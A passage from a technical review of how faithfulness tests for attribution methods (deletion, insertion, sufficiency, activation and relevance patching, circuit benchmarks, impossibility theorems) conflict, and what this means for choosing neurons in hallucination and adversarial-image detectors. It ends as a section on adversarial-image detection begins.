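Several other common tests also remove or keep the top-scoring inputs. Let s(x) be the output for the predicted class and R the set of top-scoring inputs. Two tests use this set directly:

$$\mathrm{Comp}(R)=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \mathrm{Suff}(R)=s(x)-s(x_{R})$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in output after removing R, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything except R, so a low value is good, despite the name. An insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting from a blank or blurred input and restoring the highest-scoring parts first. The output should rise quickly. Researchers summarise each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

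Infidelity also takes the size of the scores into account. It treats the list of scores φ as a prediction of how much the output falls when the input changes by I, and averages the squared error:

$$\mathrm{Infd}(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\varphi^{\top} I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows with a toy model that these tests can conflict. The model has four features, each present or absent, and gives the following outputs.

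| Features present | All four | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Explanation A gives the features scores of 2, 4, 3 and 1, so its top two are features 2 and 3. Keeping only these gives an output of 7, and removing them gives 5, so its sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13 and its comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. Explanation B gives scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3, so its top two are features 3 and 4. Keeping only these gives 6, and removing them gives 1, so its sufficiency is 14 and its comprehensiveness is 19. A is better on sufficiency and B on comprehensiveness.

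A third explanation scores each feature by how much the output falls when that feature alone is removed: 12, 3, 2 and 1. Its infidelity is 0 if the changes are single removals, compared with 25.5 for A and 28 for B. But it does worse than both on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of 1, so its sufficiency is 19, and its comprehensiveness is 14. Similarly, on short film reviews, AttnLRP matched leave-one-out less closely than CP-LRP but did better in a deletion test.

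Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests have different targets, and that none is a faulty measurement of another's. A list of scores can be used to predict what each change would do, to rank inputs by importance, or to pick out a set of inputs that is enough to produce the output. Each test checks one of these uses, so users have to decide which one they need before choosing a test.

This explains why sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ, but it does less to explain why a ranking changes when random colours replace average ones, because few users have a reason to prefer one replacement to the other. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim being tested or part of how it is measured.

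Their main application is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one.

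Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one doesn't always work either, because it misses redundant factors, just as ablating one node at a time misses redundant nodes. Anyone designing a filter that keeps a fixed number of nodes has to make the same choice whenever nodes act in combination.

### Scattered and smooth maps

*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) found a similar conflict between insertion and deletion on 5,000 ordinary photographs. These are its results for ResNet-50.

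| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.499 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.165 |
| LRP | 0.440 | 0.076 |
| Occlusion | 0.255 | 0.107 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.237 | 0.062 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.168 | 0.104 |

Integrated gradients scores best on the deletion test but second worst on the insertion test, while Grad-CAM scores worst on deletion but second best on insertion. LRP is the only method in the top half on both tests.

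Much of the conflict comes from how scattered or smooth the maps are. Integrated gradients gives high scores to scattered pixels. Removing them quickly disrupts the network's prediction, but restoring them doesn't produce a recognisable patch of the object. Grad-CAM marks large smooth areas, which has the opposite effect. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps from integrated gradients, the insertion result improved from 0.237 to 0.377 and the deletion result worsened from 0.062 to 0.131. Blurring moved the method much of the way from one end of the table to the other, even though it adds no information about the network.

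The two tests also gave conflicting results about which images a method explained well, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.84 after the scales were aligned so that higher meant better on both. Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the tests are based on opposite standards for a good explanation. But part of the effect may come from the images themselves. If the network can recognise an image from a few pixels, its output stays high in both tests, which counts as good for insertion and bad for deletion.

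### Inputs unlike the training data

The most serious objection to all these tests is that removing inputs produces images and texts unlike anything in the training data. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in training. One network learns to output x₁ and another 2x₁ − x₂. They agree on every training example, and both output 1 when x₁ = x₂ = 1. But setting x₂ to zero leaves the first network's output at 1 and raises the second's to 2. The test result therefore depends on how each network behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

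Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants to know. The second network subtracts x₂, so a score of −1 correctly describes the function. But the score gives little information about how the network behaves on real inputs, where x₂ never changes alone.

Researchers have tried to fix the tests in at least three ways. One is to retrain the network using ROAR (remove and retrain), a procedure that Tomsett and colleagues describe. It removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training image and trains a new network on the result. Images with missing pixels then resemble the training data, and if the scores were right, the new network should be much less accurate than the original. This takes a lot of computation and evaluates only the method as a whole, not individual maps.

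Retraining also means that ROAR measures whether the removed pixels held information about the label that the remaining pixels lack, not whether the original network used them. Suppose an image contains the same clue twice and the original network uses only one copy. A correct attribution marks that copy, but after its removal the retrained network can learn from the other, and its accuracy doesn't fall.

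### Controlling how much text remains

A gentler fix is to remove inputs at random, with probabilities based on their scores. Soft-NS and Soft-NC are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that do this for language models. If a word has a score of 0.8, Soft-NS has an 80% chance of keeping it, and Soft-NC has an 80% chance of removing it. Both tests measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change, relative to the change when all the words are removed.

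*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that these tests favor methods that give high scores in general. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores reached 0.132 on Soft-NS, while six established methods reached 0.032 to 0.089. The test kept about 80 words on average with the random scores and 8 to 21 with the six methods, so the random scores gave the model more text to work with.

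The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where m is the number of words. For example, one method scores four words 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The order is the same, but the first method keeps 2 words on average and the second keeps 1.2. With π = 0.3, squaring the first method's scores makes the two identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

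After this correction, random scores did worse on sufficiency than every real method on both Llama and Mistral, averaged over five datasets. Comprehensiveness separated the real methods from random scores much less clearly. On one of the two models, three established methods scored slightly below random. On the other, all nine sets of scores, including the random ones, fell between 0.490 and 0.520.

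Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them its lead depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Without that dataset, its average would be 0.55, behind three older methods, including raw attention at 0.57. The BoolQ results also suggest that controlling the amount of text doesn't make the altered inputs normal. On that model, partly erased BoolQ prompts changed the output about 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as fully erased ones.

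On short film reviews with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept about 50–65% of the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs the surrounding words for context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the evidence is weakest at the top of the ranking, the part a filter keeping 1% of nodes would use.

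### Training on masked inputs

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) change the model instead of the test in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, trained the language model Steerling-8B to restore words hidden by a mask symbol, with the hidden share varying randomly from none to all of the text, so masked text is a familiar kind of input for the model. Its average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, although its design includes other constraints besides masking.

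Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions, relative to a chosen family of changes and a tolerance ξ. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of each change to within the tolerance:

$$|\Delta \ell-\widehat{\Delta \ell}|\le \xi$$

where Δℓ is the observed change in the output and the second term is the change that the scores predict. Validity means that the model's training covered the changed states. By this definition, ordinary gradients usually fail on agreement, because they describe tiny changes while users care about large ones. Blanking out words in an ordinary model fails on validity.

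The toy model shows why the family of changes matters. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 predict every single removal exactly, so they meet the agreement condition even with a tolerance of zero. But when features 3 and 4 are removed together, the scores predict a fall of 2 + 1 = 3, while the output falls by 19, an error of 16. Masked training helps with validity, but it doesn't make scores for single words add up correctly for pairs.

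The definition also covers changes to a model's internal variables. Such a change is valid if the new value stays within the range the variable takes in practice. Setting a node to zero is invalid if its activation normally varies between 9 and 10. Masked training is rarely an option for someone building a detector, though, because the detector usually has to monitor an existing model.

### A recent ranking

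*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method, VTRACE, with AttnLRP and six other existing methods on models that answer questions about images. VTRACE follows influence from each word or image patch through all the intermediate steps of the model's written reasoning. The researchers kept the written response fixed, blurred or restored image patches in order of their scores, and measured how probable the response was after each change. These are some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at the image.

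| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion, with score sizes | Deletion, with score sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.392 | 0.547 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.528 |
| Attention rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.399 | 0.566 |

The first two columns depend only on the order of the scores. The last two also depend on their sizes, so a method does worse if, for example, a patch has 30% of the total score but restoring it recovers only 10% of the lost probability. AttnLRP beats FlashTrace, a method from 2026, when only the order counts, and loses to it when the sizes count too. On another dataset, MMMU-Pro, attention rollout came first of the seven existing methods on insertion and fifth on deletion.

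VTRACE leads in every column, and one part of its design resembles the test. To balance the scores it gives images and text, VTRACE replaces each with padding and measures how much less probable the response becomes. When the test covers both images and text, it also replaces text with padding. This overlap explains little of the lead. Without the balancing step, VTRACE's average insertion score on images and text together fell only from 0.610 to 0.602, and its results for images alone didn't change.

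The ranking is evidence that, for these models and this way of removing inputs, VTRACE's order matches changes in the response's probability better than AttnLRP's. It doesn't show that VTRACE gives a truer account of the model's internal computation. Walker and Ewetz (2025) make this distinction about their own method, CAGE, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. CAGE also traces influence through intermediate text, and it improved faithfulness results by up to 40% on average. But it discards negative scores and assumes that influence spreads linearly, and they describe it as an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of what the model computes.

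The ranking is even less useful for choosing neurons. VTRACE scores words and image patches and combines the contributions of all layers and heads, so it doesn't score individual neurons. AttnLRP does, so a detector builder might reasonably choose it even though it ranks lower in the table.

### Choosing a method for nodes

Most of these tests evaluate scores for inputs, and a method that ranks words well may rank neurons badly. Testing a node ranking requires changing the nodes themselves, but some lessons from the input tests still apply.

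The tests are most useful for ruling methods out. A method for selecting nodes should at least beat a random ranking and a ranking that ignores how the network uses the nodes. For images, the edge detector provides that second ranking. For nodes, a natural equivalent is ranking by activation alone, since gradient times activation tends to favour very active nodes even in an untrained network. Every method should select the same number of nodes. Otherwise, a method with a lower effective threshold may win just by keeping more nodes, as the random scores did on Soft-NS.

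The test should match how the filter will be used. An engineer who wants to say that the output depends on the selected nodes needs a comprehensiveness or deletion test, while one who wants a small set of nodes that can reproduce the output alone needs a sufficiency test. A filter that keeps the top 1% of nodes uses only the order of the scores, but one that keeps nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence also uses the sizes of the scores.

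None of these tests measures whether a node's activation helps to detect a hallucination or an altered image. Retraining comes closest if it is applied to the detector instead of the network. The engineer removes the selected nodes, retrains the detector on the others, and then repeats the process with the same number of random nodes removed to compare accuracy. Retraining a whole network takes a lot of computation, but a simple probe usually trains quickly. If removing the selected nodes lowers accuracy no more than removing random ones, the selected nodes may still be informative, but the rest of the network carries much the same information.

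## Do the scores predict what happens when a node is changed?

To check an internal node's score, a researcher has to change the node, usually by activation patching. This gives the true effect of that particular change, but each node needs its own run of the network. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a 1,024-token prompt. They count each neuron separately at each token.

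Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all these effects at once, treating the output as a linear function of each node's value. It can miss an important node where that approximation is poor.

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found the same problem in attention heads as in the saturation example with a and b. For example, if a head compares two words and the first word's score is 6 higher than the second's, the softmax gives the first word a weight of 0.998, and the slope at that point is only 0.0025. If patching a query changes the difference from 6 to −2, the weight drops to 0.12. This is a fall of 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

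AtP\*, an improved version of AtP, recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Gradient estimates can also miss a node whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a node raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by a tenth, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the node looks ten times less important than it is. AtP\* handles this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute results. In a 12-layer network, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking each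 of the other ten gives 0.1. The sum is 11, and dividing by the number of layers minus one gives 1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence of these numbers, but the node is no longer ranked far too low.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, measuring how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of nodes, and the attention fix reduced the number further. GradDrop recovered three important neurons in the largest model. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so it must have a different explanation, perhaps two indirect effects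 that cancel.

Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because cancellation depends on the prompt. GradDrop should therefore help most in a detector that scores nodes separately for each input.

### Averaging the gradient

EAP, or edge attribution patching, applies the same estimate to the connections between nodes. EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs:

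$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \big(n_k(x^*) - n_k(x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial n_k}\right|_{x+\frac{s}{K}(x^*-x)}$$

Most of EAP-IG's benefit over plain EAP may come from using the gradients at both x and x\*. A baseline that averages only those two gradients clearly beat plain EAP, and five-step EAP-IG beat the baseline on just one of six tasks, subject–verb agreement. In the saturation example, the two gradients are 0 and 1, so the baseline gives a and b a score of 0.5 each.

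*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) identifies an avoidable error that EAP-IG still makes. EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, including steps where the node's activation hardly changes. Suppose the input x moves from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. The first has activation x² and contributes the square of its activation, while the second has activation x and contributes 0.8 times its activation. Patching the first branch changes the output by 1, and patching the second changes it by 0.8. EAP-IG scores them 0.67 and 0.8, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

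Conductance, which uses the node's actual change at each step, gives 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that it always ranks such branches by their patching effects. Their method, CEAP, uses conductance to choose connections and takes about as much compute as EAP-IG.

### Replacing the gradient with relevance

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP:

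$$\mathrm{RelP}_k = \big(n_k(x^*) - n_k(x)\big)\,\rho_k(x)$$

where ρₖ is the node's relevance divided by its activation. The method, relevance patching, needs no more passes than attribution patching. Like CP-LRP, it treats the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant, and at smooth non-linear functions it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.

Using the ratio instead of the slope can change the sign of an estimate. GELU, a common smooth alternative to ReLU, has a slope of −0.08 at an input of −1, but its output-to-input ratio there is 0.16. If patching moves the input from −1 to 2, the output rises by 2.11. Multiplying the input change of 3 by the slope gives an estimated fall of 0.25, while multiplying it by the ratio gives an estimated rise of 0.48. The second estimate, from relevance patching, has the right sign but is far too small. With ReLU, the ratio and the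 slope are equal, so relevance patching would not fix the example with a and b.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and relevance patching with the results of activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model continues a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The table gives each estimate's Pearson correlation with activation patching, with attribution patching first. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

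| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
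| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |

Relevance patching is more accurate in 23 of the 24 comparisons. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 large, its estimates are very good, while the other method's have no linear relation to the true effects. It does much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. One model can't establish a trend with size, but the models people want to monitor are usually at least that large.

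These correlations also describe whole layer outputs at each token, because the researchers summed the scores over all of a layer's dimensions. The scores may not be as accurate for a filter that picks single neurons. The paper's evidence on smaller units comes from subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Nodes selected by relevance patching preserved about as much of the model's performance as nodes selected by ten-step integrated gradients, and somewhat more when the nodes were neurons. About 100 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

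### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from *MIB* (2025), tests whole selections instead of single scores. Each method proposes circuits, which are sets of nodes and connections that should be enough for a task. The benchmark then patches everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual input, one that usually calls for a different answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

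$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the counterfactual one, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything patched. If m is 4 for the full network, −4 with everything patched and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75.

The benchmark repeats this for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best. The researchers also trained one further model to contain a known circuit. For that model, they report how well each method's scores separate the circuit's connections from the rest, measured as an AUROC.

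| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama 3.1, IOI | Llama 3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP, patching in averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
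| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG with a path between inputs did best on average across the benchmark's tasks. Its advantage over plain EAP is large for Qwen but disappears on the hard science questions. These results don't include AtP\* or relevance patching.

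Kramár and Rezaei Jafari judged their estimates against real patching, but real patching did worse than the estimates in two of the three tests shown. *MIB* gives two possible reasons. Patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it changes one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many together. An estimate that agrees perfectly with single patches can therefore still lead to a poor set.

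The node rows look bad partly because of how the benchmark measures circuit size. It counts all the outgoing connections of each node in a circuit, so node circuits can't be as small as circuits made of single connections.

Even good CMD results are weaker evidence than they seem for a filter that keeps the top 1% of nodes, because CMD gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the connections and everything from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, better than EAP-IG's on GPT-2.

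The benchmark's other measure, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark. The best CPR for GPT-2 on IOI was 2.43, from an average of four methods' scores. The full network would get 1. Circuits can exceed this by leaving out parts that push against the correct answer, so a high CPR shows that the selected parts help with the task, but they may not behave like the whole model.

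### How much the selection varies

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separated real variation across inputs from estimation error. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of patching each connection on many inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

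Averaging reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. But connections close to the threshold can still swap ranks, and averaging doesn't help a detector that scores each input separately.

The researchers then drew 100 samples with replacement from the same data and selected a circuit from each. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which means sharing about 89%. CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

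The choice of settings can matter even more. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters, on a task that requires naming a later year, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG with three settings:

| Patched-in value | Score combined by | Connections kept | Jaccard overlap with first row | Circuit's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | Sum | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Activation from other input | Sum | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
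| Activation from other input | Median | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 |

Méloux and colleagues describe the last circuit as almost disjoint from the first. This is partly due to their sizes, since a circuit of 10 connections can't have an overlap above 0.36 with one of 28. But the two share only three connections and make almost the same number of errors, so several different selections fit the model's behaviour about equally well. The second row's overlap of 0.571 is less worrying than it looks, because it means that all 16 connections are among the 28. Changing the patched-in value only made the circuit smaller.

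The type of ablation also affects how good a selection looks. *CircuitKIT* (2026) used EAP-IG to choose which 70% of the neurons to keep in a billion-parameter Llama model on IOI. The selection had a perfect score when the researchers patched the other 30% with activations from another input, but only 0.24 when they set them to zero. A selection by plain EAP scored 0.89 with patching and −0.35 with zeros, which means the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. For each selection, both tests remove the same neurons, but setting them to zero may also disrupt the neurons that remain.

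The circuits a method finds can vary for reasons unrelated to the task. ACDC, the method that patches connections one at a time, goes through the layers in a fixed order. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) changed only the order of the attention heads within each layer, and ACDC found substantially different circuits. EAP has no random step, but its circuits changed when the researchers changed the names in the IOI sentences.

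Studies disagree on whether rewording a prompt changes the circuit found. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, higher than between circuits from random samples. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. However, Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task, and they compared circuits from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single sentences. The result from Wu and colleagues is more relevant to a fixed set of nodes that has to work on whatever users type. In one of their examples, patching a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence encouraged singular verbs in another.

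Faithfulness can vary widely from sentence to sentence, but much of this variation comes from dividing by a small number. For one sentence, the gap between f and 1 was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 in larger circuits. For example, if the full model's preference changes by 0.002 between the two inputs and the circuit's changes by 0.162, the ratio is 81 and the gap is 80, although the two changes differ by only 0.16. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values mostly occur where the full model's change is close to zero.

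Researchers can also use the instability of the scores to improve a selection. One team in the BlackboxNLP competition rescored connections on repeated samples and dropped those whose scores changed sign. With two further changes to the selection step, the team's method had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

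### Removing what scores low

If attribution scores measure how much a network needs each part, removing the lowest-scoring parts should do little damage. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested this with LRP in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*. They scored single weights rather than nodes, using 128 general texts, and removed the lowest-scoring half of each row of every weight matrix without retraining. Removing many weights at once also tests for redundancy, because if two weights can replace each other, removing both may do damage that neither score predicts.

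They compared LRP with removing the smallest weights and with Wanda, which scores a weight by its size and the activations that pass through it. Wanda needs no backward pass and does not use the output. Each cell gives perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that actually follow, followed by average accuracy on a set of tasks.

| Removed half | TinyLlama | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
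|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.98 / 48.7% | 5.48 / 59.7% | 6.13 / 63.9% |
| Smallest weights | 24.42 / 41.4% | 16.13 / 51.3% | 206.82 / 38.8% |
| Lowest by Wanda | 11.52 / 45.5% | 6.94 / 55.9% | 9.86 / 57.1% |
| Lowest by LRP | 11.85 / 44.7% | 7.14 / 54.7% | 9.82 / 55.2% |

LRP scores clearly contain information about which weights matter, since removing the smallest weights instead of the lowest-scoring ones ruins Llama 3. But removing the lowest-scoring half still lowers Llama 3's accuracy by almost nine percentage points, so those weights aren't dispensable. LRP also does slightly worse than Wanda in five of the six comparisons, so tracing relevance from the output added nothing here. According to Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, LRP overtakes Wanda when it uses more texts.

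LRP did better at finding the parts needed for one task. With each method in its best setting, LRP found smaller sets of weights than Wanda or gradients did in OPT, a model with 125 million parameters, and these sets could still do IOI. Removing whole neurons and attention heads worked less well than removing single weights, which is a concern for filters that choose nodes.

The researchers also removed 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers concerned, that had high relevance for toxic responses and low relevance for ordinary text. Toxicity fell, and perplexity on ordinary text did not get worse. They chose the neurons using 93 prompts whose responses had toxicity scores of at least 0.9 out of 1, and measured the improvement on the same prompts. Because those scores were so high to begin with, almost any change to the model might have lowered the average. LRP did better than Wanda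 and gradients on this test, which is evidence against that explanation, but removing 100 random neurons and testing on new prompts would be a stronger check.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some scores cannot be used to reliably answer questions about small changes, however accurately they are computed. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the property already described for integrated gradients, with the output averaged over the reference inputs if there are several. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

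The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the reference lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

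Now suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, for example whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case over all models of the two kinds. Tossing a coin, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.5, does equally well.

An example with one input shows why. Let x = 1, with 0 as the reference. Three models are each linear between the points listed, and each keeps the slope of its last segment beyond x = 1. They have the following outputs.

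| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Score of x | Slope around 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at x = 1 minus the output at x = 0. A and B therefore have the same score, although increasing x raises one output and lowers the other. A and C are identical from x = 0.8 upward, but x scores 1 in one and 0 in the other.

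A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the models f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a reference that is equally often 0.8 and −0.8, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time, within the 25–50% range they derive for such models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the feature had a noticeable effect at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did on images.

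The result applies to nodes too if one treats a layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network. But it concerns changes near the current activation, and people who patch or ablate a node usually set it to a specific value that is far from the current one. In the table, the score correctly gives the effect of replacing 1 with 0. With several nodes, completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the effect of replacing all of them together, so a and b can each score 0.5 even when replacing either one alone does nothing.

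Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they do reveal the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorem doesn't cover attribution patching either, for the same reason, but that is no evidence that its estimates are good. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for strongly correlated features. Equally accurate models can rely on different features among these, so no full ranking can be faithful to each model and also stay the same across models.

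Neither theorem rules out changing the node and looking at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on exactly the changes of interest, and studies that suppress or amplify hallucination neurons do something similar. For large models, Kramár and colleagues rank all nodes by attribution patching, then actually patch the top-ranked ones, which exposes any that scored too high. Checking 1,000 neurons on one pair of prompts takes about 1,000 forward passes instead of billions.

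Nodes that scored too low are harder to find. To look for them, the researchers patch random subsets of the remaining nodes and compare the average effect of subsets with and without each node. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any node the ranking missed. The test assumes that effects roughly add up when several nodes change together, so it can still miss redundant nodes like a and b.

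## How well do relevance-selected nodes detect adversarial images?

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network mislabels it. If the network labels an altered photograph of a cat "ship", activations must have changed somewhere between the pixels and the output. Detectors built on selected nodes rely on this change being visible in the most relevant nodes. In published tests, these detectors often catch more than 90% of adversarial images, but the tests rarely compare the selected nodes with random ones or include an attacker who knows about the detector.

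### Graphs of the most relevant connections

Nwaigwe and colleagues compute three statistics from their graph of the top 1% of connections by LRP relevance. The first is a node's degree, its outgoing minus its incoming connections. The second, node importance, is their measure of how close a node is to the others:

$$\mathrm{Importance}(k)=\sum_{m\neq k}2^{-d(k,m)}$$

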